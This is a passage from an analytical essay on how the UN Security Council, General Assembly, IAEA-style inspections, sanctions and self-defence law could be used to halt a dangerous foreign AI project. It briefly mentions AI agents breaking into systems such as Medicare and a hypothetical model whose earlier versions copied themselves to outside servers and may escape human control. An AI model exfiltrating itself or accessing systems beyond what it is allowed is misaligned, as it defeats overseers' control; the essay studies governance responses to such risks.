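Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the United Nations from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but it exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. A host state would probably object that a company's work within its borders is a domestic matter. That objection fails once the Council has found a threat and ordered sanctions. It is stronger against a recommendation, which is not an enforcement measure, though other states could reply that a model able to break into computers abroad is not a domestic matter. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in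 1923, in a dispute over nationality decrees in Tunis and Morocco, that the boundary of domestic jurisdiction shifts as international relations develop.

No court has a general power to strike down a Council resolution, but courts can interfere with how states apply one. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a European asset freeze on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Council's al-Qaeda sanctions list, partly because nobody had shown him the evidence or let him answer it. An AI company on a sanctions list would surely make the same argument, especially if the evidence came from a rival state's intelligence service.

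### Whether an AI project can threaten the peace

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has interpreted the phrase broadly, applying it to terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and trafficking in small arms, sometimes without a particular country in mind. France has argued that AI is also such a threat because it gives more people access to dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. However, the centre's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) describes the place of AI under Article 39 as "underdeveloped".

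The Council has found a threat to peace in a case further removed from war than France's argument requires. In September 2014, as Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, it adopted Resolution 2177, which determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. The reasoning was partly conventional, since the outbreak could have caused unrest in countries still recovering from civil wars. All fifteen members voted in favour, and more than 130 states co-sponsored the text.

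Brazil told the meeting that Ebola was primarily a health emergency and a development problem. This reflected a wider worry that the Council would take over work that belongs to the World Health Organization and the General Assembly, where far more states have a say. If any grave problem can count as a threat to the peace, Article 39 hardly limits the Council.

Resolution 2177, on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, is a limited precedent for stopping an AI project because the three affected governments wanted help. The Council mostly urged other states to lift travel restrictions and send medical staff, and it neither invoked Chapter VII nor ordered sanctions. The resolution supports the idea that something without hostile intent can threaten the peace, but it offers little guidance on coercing an unwilling host state.

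COVID-19 is a less encouraging comparison. The World Health Organization (WHO) called the disease a pandemic on 11 March 2020. The Council did not pass its first resolution on it until 1 July, after the United States and China had argued over whether the text should mention the WHO. The resolution called the pandemic only "likely to endanger" peace, a phrase from the Charter's chapter on peaceful settlement. An AI emergency would involve the same two states, and both would have much more to lose from the wording.

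Resolution 1540 is the closer model for law-making. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII in April 2004, less than three months after the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling weapons technology abroad. It requires every state to refuse help to non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw their efforts, and to control the materials they would need. Unlike most Chapter VII resolutions, which respond to a particular crisis, it set general rules with no end date, much like a treaty that no state could decline to join. The Council had set such rules once before, in 2001, against the financing of terrorism.

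India objected that such law-making could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Pakistan, which had a seat that year, complained that fifteen states were legislating for the rest, but then voted in favour. Supporters replied that existing treaties left a gap concerning terrorists, and that a new one would take years to negotiate. The objection is especially strong for AI, because the two countries with the most capable developers would both have a veto over the rules. The resolution is also weak in practice, because it set no penalty for a state that does nothing. The committee it created was still briefing the Council in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026).

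An AI version of Resolution 1540 could oblige each state to license training runs above a FLOP threshold, guard the finished weights and report serious incidents. The existing resolution might already cover some models, because the materials states must control under it include technology on national control lists that could help someone design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a state put a model's weights on its list, they might qualify. Nobody has tested that reading, and it would not help stop a government's own project, because the resolution defines non-state actors as those who act without a state's lawful authority.

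### Nine votes and no veto

A Chapter VII decision passes if at least nine of the fifteen members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) votes against it. The other ten members serve two-year terms and have no veto. The Charter requires the permanent members' "concurring votes", but the Council has long allowed them to abstain without blocking a decision, and the International Court of Justice accepted the practice in 1971.

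A resolution with nine votes in favor, none against and six abstentions therefore passes. One with eight in favor, none against and seven abstentions fails because it is one vote short. A vote of fourteen to one also fails if the vote against comes from a permanent member, so one permanent member can block a resolution that would otherwise take seven members to block.

If the dangerous project is in the United States, the United States can veto enforcement measures against it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from votes on peaceful settlement, where the Council can do little more than recommend. If Australia had brought the Medicare breach to the Council as a dispute with the United States, Washington should have abstained on a recommendation, though members have largely ignored that rule for decades. It could still have vetoed sanctions. Other members could have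 put the breach on the agenda, because procedural decisions need nine votes and no permanent member can veto them. Washington would then have had to defend OpenAI in public, or at least listen to the discussion.

A project in China has the same protection. Beijing has been friendlier to the United Nations on AI governance, and one of its ambassadors called the organisation the "main channel" for it, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026). China risks little by taking that position as long as it can veto any measure against a Chinese developer. A US government that wanted to hold back a Chinese project would get further with chip controls, which it can impose without other states' votes.

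The Council could act more easily against a state that has no veto and no permanent member willing to use one on its behalf. Suppose such a state let a company train a model that American and Chinese intelligence agencies both believed could design a pandemic virus. Neither power would want the model to exist, and a resolution against it could well get the nine votes it needs. The Council could demand a pause, ban chip sales to the country and authorise other states to seize the data centre. The host could speak in the debate but not vote. Coercion of this kind is plausible, since the Council has imposed sanctions over nuclear programmes in Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

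Few states with a serious AI project are so isolated, though. Russia vetoed more than a dozen resolutions on Syria during the Syrian civil war, and a Gulf state whose data centres serve American companies could hope for similar help from the United States. It is also hard to get all five permanent members to let a resolution through. If each were 80 per cent likely to do so, independently of the others, all five would do so only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

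The Council can thus most easily act against projects that are probably well behind the frontier. Its authority would matter more if the United States and China agreed to limit their own developers and wanted everyone else to follow, because a resolution could make their agreement binding on all states. Removing the veto would require a separate treaty or an amendment to the Charter, and every permanent member would have to ratify the amendment.

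### When a veto blocks the Council

The General Assembly has 193 members and no veto. On questions of peace and security, it needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, which is 129 votes if every member votes. But it can only make recommendations. Article 11 requires it to refer any question that needs "action" to the Council, and the International Court of Justice has interpreted "action" to mean coercive measures.

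The 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution gives the General Assembly a larger role when a veto has stopped the Security Council from acting. Any nine Council members can call an emergency session of the Assembly, because that vote is procedural and cannot be vetoed. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures such as sanctions. It can recommend force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, so it could not recommend force against an AI project that was dangerous but had harmed nobody.

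In May 1951, while Chinese troops were fighting UN forces in Korea, the General Assembly recommended that states stop sending China arms, oil and other strategic goods. A similar recommendation on AI chips would not be binding, but it would give political cover to governments that wanted to refuse sales. The state hosting the project might still ignore it, as Russia did when 141 states voted in March 2022 to demand that it withdraw from Ukraine.

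The Assembly is better placed to help with finding. It has created the scientific panel on AI, and it could ask the International Court of Justice whether states have a legal duty to prevent AI projects on their territory from harming other countries. Since 2022 it has also held a debate after each veto in the Council, usually within ten working days, so a permanent member that vetoed action against a dangerous project would soon face questions about it.

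### What states and companies have asked the Council to do

The Council has held several meetings on AI since 2023, and none appears to have produced a binding decision. At the first, which the United Kingdom called in July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a new international body like those for nuclear energy and aviation, according to CNN. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse", but he wanted international rules loose enough for countries to regulate in their own way. The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, wanted governance based on democracy, human rights and security. The American delegate warned mainly against states using AI to censor or repress people.

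The United States called the next formal meeting, in December 2024, when military AI was a more prominent concern. Guterres asked for "international guard-rails" and said states must keep AI out of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. Fu Cong, by then China's ambassador, objected to a small group of countries deciding how to govern AI (Zhang, 2024, *China's envoy*). At another debate in September 2025, Yoshua Bengio told members that scientists still did not know how to design AI that would reliably follow instructions and not harm people.

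Loss of control became the main subject only on 23 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins. France held the Council's presidency, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for international regulation. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, promised to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global safety standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The United States belongs to the G20 too, so moving the issue there would not remove its opposition.

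MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Michael Kratsios rejected a global scheme, urged each country to legislate for its own people, and pointed to the government's work with frontier developers on testing new models. His position still allows national intervention, as the Fable 5 order had already shown.

China's position is less clear. Fu called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). He also attacked "certain major Powers" for using monopoly to keep their technological lead, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN, but that is a weaker position than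 agreeing that outsiders could halt a project in China.

Borenstein and Peltz understood Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as asking for real controls on how powerful AI becomes. The specific proposals that Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists from the two men were milder. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing information about threats. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. That sounds like a condition for stopping, but he did not say who would judge the evidence. Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, methods for states to verify one another's commitments, and common tests for loss of control. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted companies to be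 required to share complete records of what their agents had done. He was at least as worried about a few companies or countries holding all the powerful AI. A global power to stop projects could make that danger worse.

Bengio's proposal went furthest. He called for licences for frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). A licensing authority could refuse permission before a project became dangerous. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice: "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can." The brief pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer partly support him. Most of the other proposals would help states find a danger but would not settle who decides what to do about it.

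The Council returned to the subject on 24 November 2026, when Latvia convened an open debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Representatives of 85 states took part, according to VietnamPlus' *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026), and much of the discussion concerned peacekeeping, disinformation and weapons. Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI, shared methods of verifying risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said the Council had a "special duty" to keep competition over technology from destabilising the world. India asked states to respect sovereignty when using new technologies in conflicts, and Russia's ambassador said that the UN Charter and existing international law remained as relevant as ever.

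*Aware but Unwired* proposes regular briefings on AI and a clearer account of when AI risks meet the test in Article 39. It argues that a dedicated AI body would need agreement among the permanent members that does not exist. These proposals are modest but sensible, because the Council has no standing source of technical advice on AI. In an emergency, its members would have to judge a training run on whatever evidence the accusing state chose to show them.

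### The US–China channel

Two days after the September meeting, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' texts. The American text uses the term "Super Intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses "AI". Each text covers the channel in one sentence, without giving a start date or defining an incident.

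Analysts disagree about what should trigger the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one at Medicare would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report incidents. The United States has no general federal rule requiring this, so its government might have nothing to pass on until a company volunteered a report.

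The channel would give neither government a right to stop the other's projects. It could still make the Council more useful, because both governments would have to accept the same evidence to pass a resolution against a project in a third country, and they have little practice sharing evidence. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

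In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that the US and China also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He described the alert channel as a work in progress, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described it as under development on 12 November.

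## How inspections and sanctions worked against nuclear programmes

The closest precedent for an international authority to stop AI projects is the effort to stop new nuclear weapons programmes. An inspection agency establishes the facts, and the Security Council can respond to its reports with sanctions or military force. Iraq gave up its weapons programmes under this pressure, though the American and British governments did not believe it had. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the pressure, and Iran's case remains unresolved after more than twenty years.

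### From an inspection to a sanction

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept inspections, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration by weighing and sampling the material, sealing containers, installing cameras, and wiping surfaces for particles that show how far uranium has been enriched.

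The agency defines a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its inspectors aim to detect a missing significant quantity within a month if the material could go almost directly into a weapon, three months if it is still in spent fuel, and a year if it would need further enrichment.

Article XII.C of the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) 1957 Statute sets out what happens when inspectors find a violation, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains.

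1. The inspectors report it to the agency's director general.
2. The director general passes the report to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states.
3. The Board decides whether the facts amount to non-compliance. A majority is enough, and no member has a veto. If the answer is yes, the Board calls on the state to put things right.
4. The Board reports the state to all the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. This is a non-compliance referral.
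5. The Council decides what to do, which may be nothing.

The Statute says "shall" at each of the reporting steps, so the process should be close to automatic. In practice the Board decides when to vote. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to a Reuters report on MyJoyOnline. It did not refer that finding to the Council until 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months later. (The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, but the referral itself cites the 2025 resolution, according to The Express Tribune (2026).)

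The Board can also express serious concern without finding non-compliance, as it did in 2004 after South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. Kaplow (2015) argues that governments look at a violator's other treaty memberships to judge its intentions before they decide whether punishing it is worthwhile. South Korea, an American ally with a good record, fits that account. By 2022 the Board had found only six states in non-compliance, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022): Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. In Romania's case, a new government reported what the old dictatorship had done.

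The four functions of intervention thus fall to different bodies. Inspectors establish the facts, but the Board, a group of governments, draws the legal conclusion. The Council decides how to respond. Customs officers, banks and navies in every member state carry out the decision, while a Council committee and a panel of experts watch for evasion. Almost no one performs the fourth function, review. Safeguards agreements let a state take some disputes to arbitration, but not disputes over the Board's findings about missing material.

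### Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site at Tuwaitha and reported nothing wrong. Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site. Iraq had not declared those buildings, and the inspectors had no routine right to enter them. The programme became known only because Iraq lost the Gulf War.

UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme, and missiles with a range above 150 km. The IAEA took charge of dismantling the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. The trade embargo the Council had imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait would stay until Iraq complied. Inspectors had the legal right to go anywhere, but in September 1991 Iraqi soldiers held a team in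 a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to hand back documents about the bomb programme.

UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. It also exposed serious lies by Iraq, above all its denial until 1995 that it had developed biological weapons. Iraq accused the commission of spying for Washington, and American officials later admitted that US agents had worked on the inspection teams. On 16 December 1998, after UNSCOM reported that Iraq was still obstructing it, the inspectors left and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. The attack deprived outside governments of their best source of information, because Iraq did not let inspectors return for almost four years.

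By the time the inspectors returned in November 2002, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The evidence included aluminium tubes that the CIA believed were for enrichment centrifuges, and documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets and that the documents were forgeries. On 7 March 2003, thirteen days before the invasion began, its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. UNSCOM's successor had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, though it could not account for all the old ones.

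The American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and that its nuclear programme had ended in 1991. A US presidential commission called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraqi weapons. The independent inspectors had been much closer to the truth, but the governments that invaded relied on their own evidence. Iraq had made the mistake more likely by secretly destroying many of its weapons in 1991 and keeping few records, so it could not prove that they were gone.

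The embargo on Iraq lasted until May 2003, after the government it was meant to change had fallen. It probably helped stop Iraq from rebuilding its arsenal. It also impoverished ordinary Iraqis, and the UN Security Council has since preferred to aim sanctions at particular people, companies and goods.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but inspectors collected particles suggesting it had done so several times. In February 1993 the IAEA therefore asked to see two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's Board of Governors found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider leaving.

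A bargain with the United States in 1994 slowed the programme. North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. *From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) similarly concludes that policy towards North Korea had limited success when it included incentives. The bargain collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and withdrew from the treaty in January 2003.

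The Board referred the matter again in February, but the Council took no action for more than three years, largely because China opposed putting pressure on North Korea. North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council adopted Resolution 1718, which banned trade in major weapons and nuclear and missile technology and ordered North Korea to abandon its programme. North Korea has tested five more devices, the last in September 2017. Later resolutions banned its coal exports and capped its oil imports.

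A UN panel of experts reported for fourteen years on how North Korea evaded sanctions, until Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024. Britain accuses Russia of receiving North Korean ballistic missiles for its war in Ukraine, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026). If that is right, Russia used its veto as a permanent member of the Security Council to end the panel best placed to document its own violation. The sanctions remain in force, and a group of eleven countries now monitors them without a UN mandate.

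### Iran

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran had hidden its enrichment work for about eighteen years. In September 2005 the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement. The Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and Russia and China voted for the referral.

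The UN Security Council told Iran to stop enriching uranium in July 2006 and imposed four rounds of sanctions between December 2006 and June 2010. The sanctions restricted nuclear and missile trade, froze assets and banned many arms sales. Iran still increased its installed centrifuges from a few hundred to about 19,000. American and European measures against Iran's banks and oil did more economic damage than the UN sanctions, cutting its oil exports by about half after 2012. The size of the American and European markets made these measures damaging, and the UN resolutions made them easier to justify politically.

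Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, to keep only a small stockpile and to allow closer inspection. In return, the UN Security Council suspended its sanctions. The time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

The Iran nuclear deal also included a "snapback" procedure to get around the veto. A party to the deal could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking its promises, and the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by themselves.

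The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed those limits a year later and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021. The Fourth Freedom Forum's *Getting the Balance Right* (2021) treats the renewed enrichment as a response to the American withdrawal, and the timing supports that reading. When the United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions in 2020, most Security Council members replied that it had given up the right by leaving the deal.

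Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025, and by their account the sanctions returned on 27 September. Iran, Russia and China refuse to recognise this. Russia and China say the three European countries had no valid grounds to act, and that every remaining restriction ended when the resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025. Russia's delegation also told the Security Council that the Iranian nuclear issue was no longer on its agenda, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Britain maintains that the sanctions bind every UN member, and no court has settled the question.

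Russia and China have also kept the Council from enforcing the sanctions. The National reports that the sanctions committee has no chair and that the two governments rejected eight candidates for its expert panel. They also opposed reviving the committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that eleven Council members had supported. The snapback can therefore restore sanctions over a permanent member's objection but cannot make that member help enforce them.

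IAEA inspectors are in a worse position than in 2015. Iran suspended cooperation with them after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Before the attack, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent (NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*, 2026). By the IAEA's yardstick, that is enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency said in November 2026 that it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). It also does not know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is (JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*).

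Iran has told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that inspections of the bombed sites cannot resume while the United States threatens to attack again. On 19 November the American, British, French and German governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran has an obvious interest in keeping outsiders away from the uranium, but inspectors' reports do describe the places an attacker would want to hit.

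### How often sanctions work

Three cases are too few to judge sanctions by. The standard collection, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. Some cases had several targets or goals, so the study scores 204 outcomes. It gives each outcome two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning government achieved its aim and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and multiplies them. A score of 9 or more counts as a success. If a government got everything it wanted (4) with only minor help from sanctions (2), the outcome scores 8 and counts as a failure. Two marks of 3 are enough for a success, so "success" can mean that sanctions contributed modestly to a goal the government only partly achieved.

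| Goal of the sanctions | Outcomes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Change of regime, or democratisation | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Ending a minor military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening a military power | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| All | 204 | 70 | 34% |

Sanctions succeeded 46 per cent of the time when the sanctioning and target governments had been on cordial terms, and 19 per cent when they had been hostile. They also succeeded more often against democracies (47 per cent) than autocracies (28 per cent). Excluding Iraq, where the losses were extreme, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of its national income, and failed ones 1.6 per cent. Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to impose heavy sanctions at once, but the Council tightened its sanctions on both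 North Korea and Iran gradually.

Robert Pape, a political scientist, thought the success rate was far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997), he re-examined the previous edition of the collection, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and there was no more credible explanation for the concession. Only five cases passed, a success rate of about 4 per cent of the 115. Of the other 35 claimed successes, he attributed 18 to force, found no real concession in 8, classed 6 as trade disputes and could not decide on 3.

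One of the cases Pape reclassified as failures was nuclear. In 1976 Taiwan promised the United States that it would not reprocess nuclear fuel, which is a step towards extracting plutonium. The collection had counted this as a success, but Taiwan carried on in secret.

Pape's test is a useful correction, but it tends to credit force when the cause is disputed. For example, he attributes the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, while many historians give more weight to American financial pressure on the pound. He also asks only whether sanctions work alone, but governments usually combine them with threats and offers. The true success rate of sanctions probably lies between the two counts, and is nearer to Pape's when leaders are being asked to give up a weapon they think they need to survive.

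Both counts include only cases in which a government imposed sanctions or openly threatened them. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014) argues that this leaves out most of what nuclear sanctions achieve. He used a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, new data on American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against new nuclear programmes a credible threat, sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way but have discouraged other states from starting one. States that depend on the United States for trade and protection are the most open to this pressure. The states that started programmes anyway were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose.

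Studies that look only at governments that started a weapons programme could greatly understate the effect of sanctions. Suppose twenty governments consider building a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters fifteen of them. The other five start, and sanctions stop one. A researcher who looks only at those five would report a success rate of 20 per cent, although sanctions kept sixteen of the twenty governments, or 80 per cent, from getting the bomb.

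States that depend on the United States often have its military protection too, and so have less need of a bomb. The statistics can therefore only partly separate the effect of fearing sanctions from the effect of having an alliance. The deterrent effect of sanctions may also be fading. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that American non-proliferation policy is losing its force as the balance of power shifts, domestic politics becomes more polarised and other countries see the United States as less legitimate. Sanctions also work badly if the target does not believe that giving way will end them. Miller (2019) recommended making relief prompt and meaningful, which is harder now that the United States has withdrawn from the Iran deal.

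### What carries over to AI

A large AI project is in some ways easier to find than a secret enrichment plant. A centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year could draw less than a megawatt of electricity, and Iran built one inside a mountain. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips needs about 150 megawatts and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Few companies make the chips, so an agency could count them as the IAEA counts kilograms of uranium.

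Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Enrichment leaves particles that show how close the uranium was to weapons grade, and inspectors can find them years later. But the same AI chips can train a dangerous model one month and forecast the weather the next, and the two uses look much the same from outside the building. An inspector would need access to the computers, or records that the operator could not fake.

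Material accounting does not work once a model exists. It can detect the theft of a kilogram of plutonium because the store becomes a kilogram lighter, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Like Iraq, a developer ordered to delete a model could not prove that it had kept nothing, and inspectors would have no soil or debris to test.

Nuclear technology and AI both have peaceful and dangerous uses. A centrifuge, for example, can make reactor fuel or bomb material. The Iran deal addressed this by capping uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent, which is far too low for a bomb and which inspectors can measure. The nearest equivalent for AI is a threshold on training compute, measured in FLOP, which is a much weaker indicator of danger. A government that wanted to accuse a rival's project could therefore more easily dispute what the evidence meant, as Washington did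 when it claimed that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges.

The nuclear process is also slow. North Korea took nearly four years from leaving the treaty to its first test, and the Council still failed to prevent it. On the earlier assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, in about 29 days. It could complete fifteen such training runs in succession in the 454 days between the IAEA Board's latest finding against Iran and its referral of the case. An AI agency would therefore need the power to suspend a run while its members debated, a power the IAEA has never had over a nuclear plant.

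The nuclear programmes that led to sanctions belonged to governments, while private companies build most frontier AI. This helps in one respect, because a company needs foreign customers, investors and chips, and so cannot endure sanctions for twenty years as North Korea has. But a government may not know what its companies are doing, and the companies will worry that inspectors could leak their methods to competitors. The nuclear industry had the same worry about centrifuge designs. In the early 1980s, six countries with enrichment technology worked out a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency. Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, a limited number of times a year, under rules that protected commercial secrets. A similar arrangement could work for data centres.

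Miller's findings suggest that sanctions would do most to discourage states that have not yet started a frontier project and depend on American chips. A Gulf state or a small European one might well decide the project was not worth the risk. The United States and China started long ago, and both are much harder to hurt than Iran. China is also trying to make its own chips, which would leave it less exposed to sanctions.

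None of the states that the UN Security Council has sanctioned over nuclear weapons had a veto. The five recognised nuclear powers accept some IAEA inspections voluntarily, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require them to give up their weapons programmes first. The IAEA's Board has never referred any of them to the Council. An AI agency with the same design could inspect an American or Chinese data centre only with that government's consent, and the government could then veto any sanctions over what the inspectors found.

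## When a state may use force or sabotage without Security Council approval

A state that cannot get a Security Council resolution might consider stopping a foreign AI project on its own. International law allows it to use force in very few cases, but is somewhat less restrictive about covert action.

Suppose a company is six weeks from finishing a training run. A foreign intelligence service has stolen the company's test results, which show earlier versions of the model copying themselves to outside servers. The service's experts believe the finished model will probably escape human control. The host state has seen the same results and refuses to act. The foreign government wants to know whether it may lawfully bomb or sabotage the data centre.

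### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence. A missile strike on a privately owned data centre is still a use of force against the host state, because the missile lands on that state's territory.

Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* lists three exceptions, which apply when the host state agrees, the Security Council authorises the force, or the state using it acts in self-defence. A host state might plausibly agree if, for example, it was small and found that a company on its territory was running a model that the local police did not know how to shut down. It could then ask a foreign government for help, and the operation would have to stay within what the host had allowed. In the case above, the host has refused, so this exception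 does not apply.

The remaining legal basis is self-defence. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures. The state must report its actions to the Council at once, and it bears the burden of justifying them, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains in an analysis of the war in Iran. Under customary law, the force must also be necessary, meaning that peaceful methods have failed or would fail, and proportionate to the threat.

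Article 51 of the UN Charter, as written, allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", so it does not cover bombing a data centre when no attack has occurred. A foreign government that wanted to bomb one would have to argue that an attack is coming.

### How close an attack must be

The usual starting point is the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that rebels against British rule in Canada used to carry men and supplies across the Niagara River. In December 1837, British forces crossed into New York, killed at least one American and set the boat on fire. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the test and claimed to have met it.

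Many governments infer from this exchange that a state may strike first when an armed attack is imminent, which is called anticipatory self-defence. *Critical Analysis of the Eroding Threshold*, by Senaratne and Mahingoda, points out that the International Court of Justice has never explicitly endorsed it. Preventive force is used against a danger that may appear later, and most states and lawyers consider it illegal. For example, a strike on a runway where enemy bombers are taxiing with orders to attack is anticipatory, while a strike on a factory the enemy is building that could one day make bombers is preventive.

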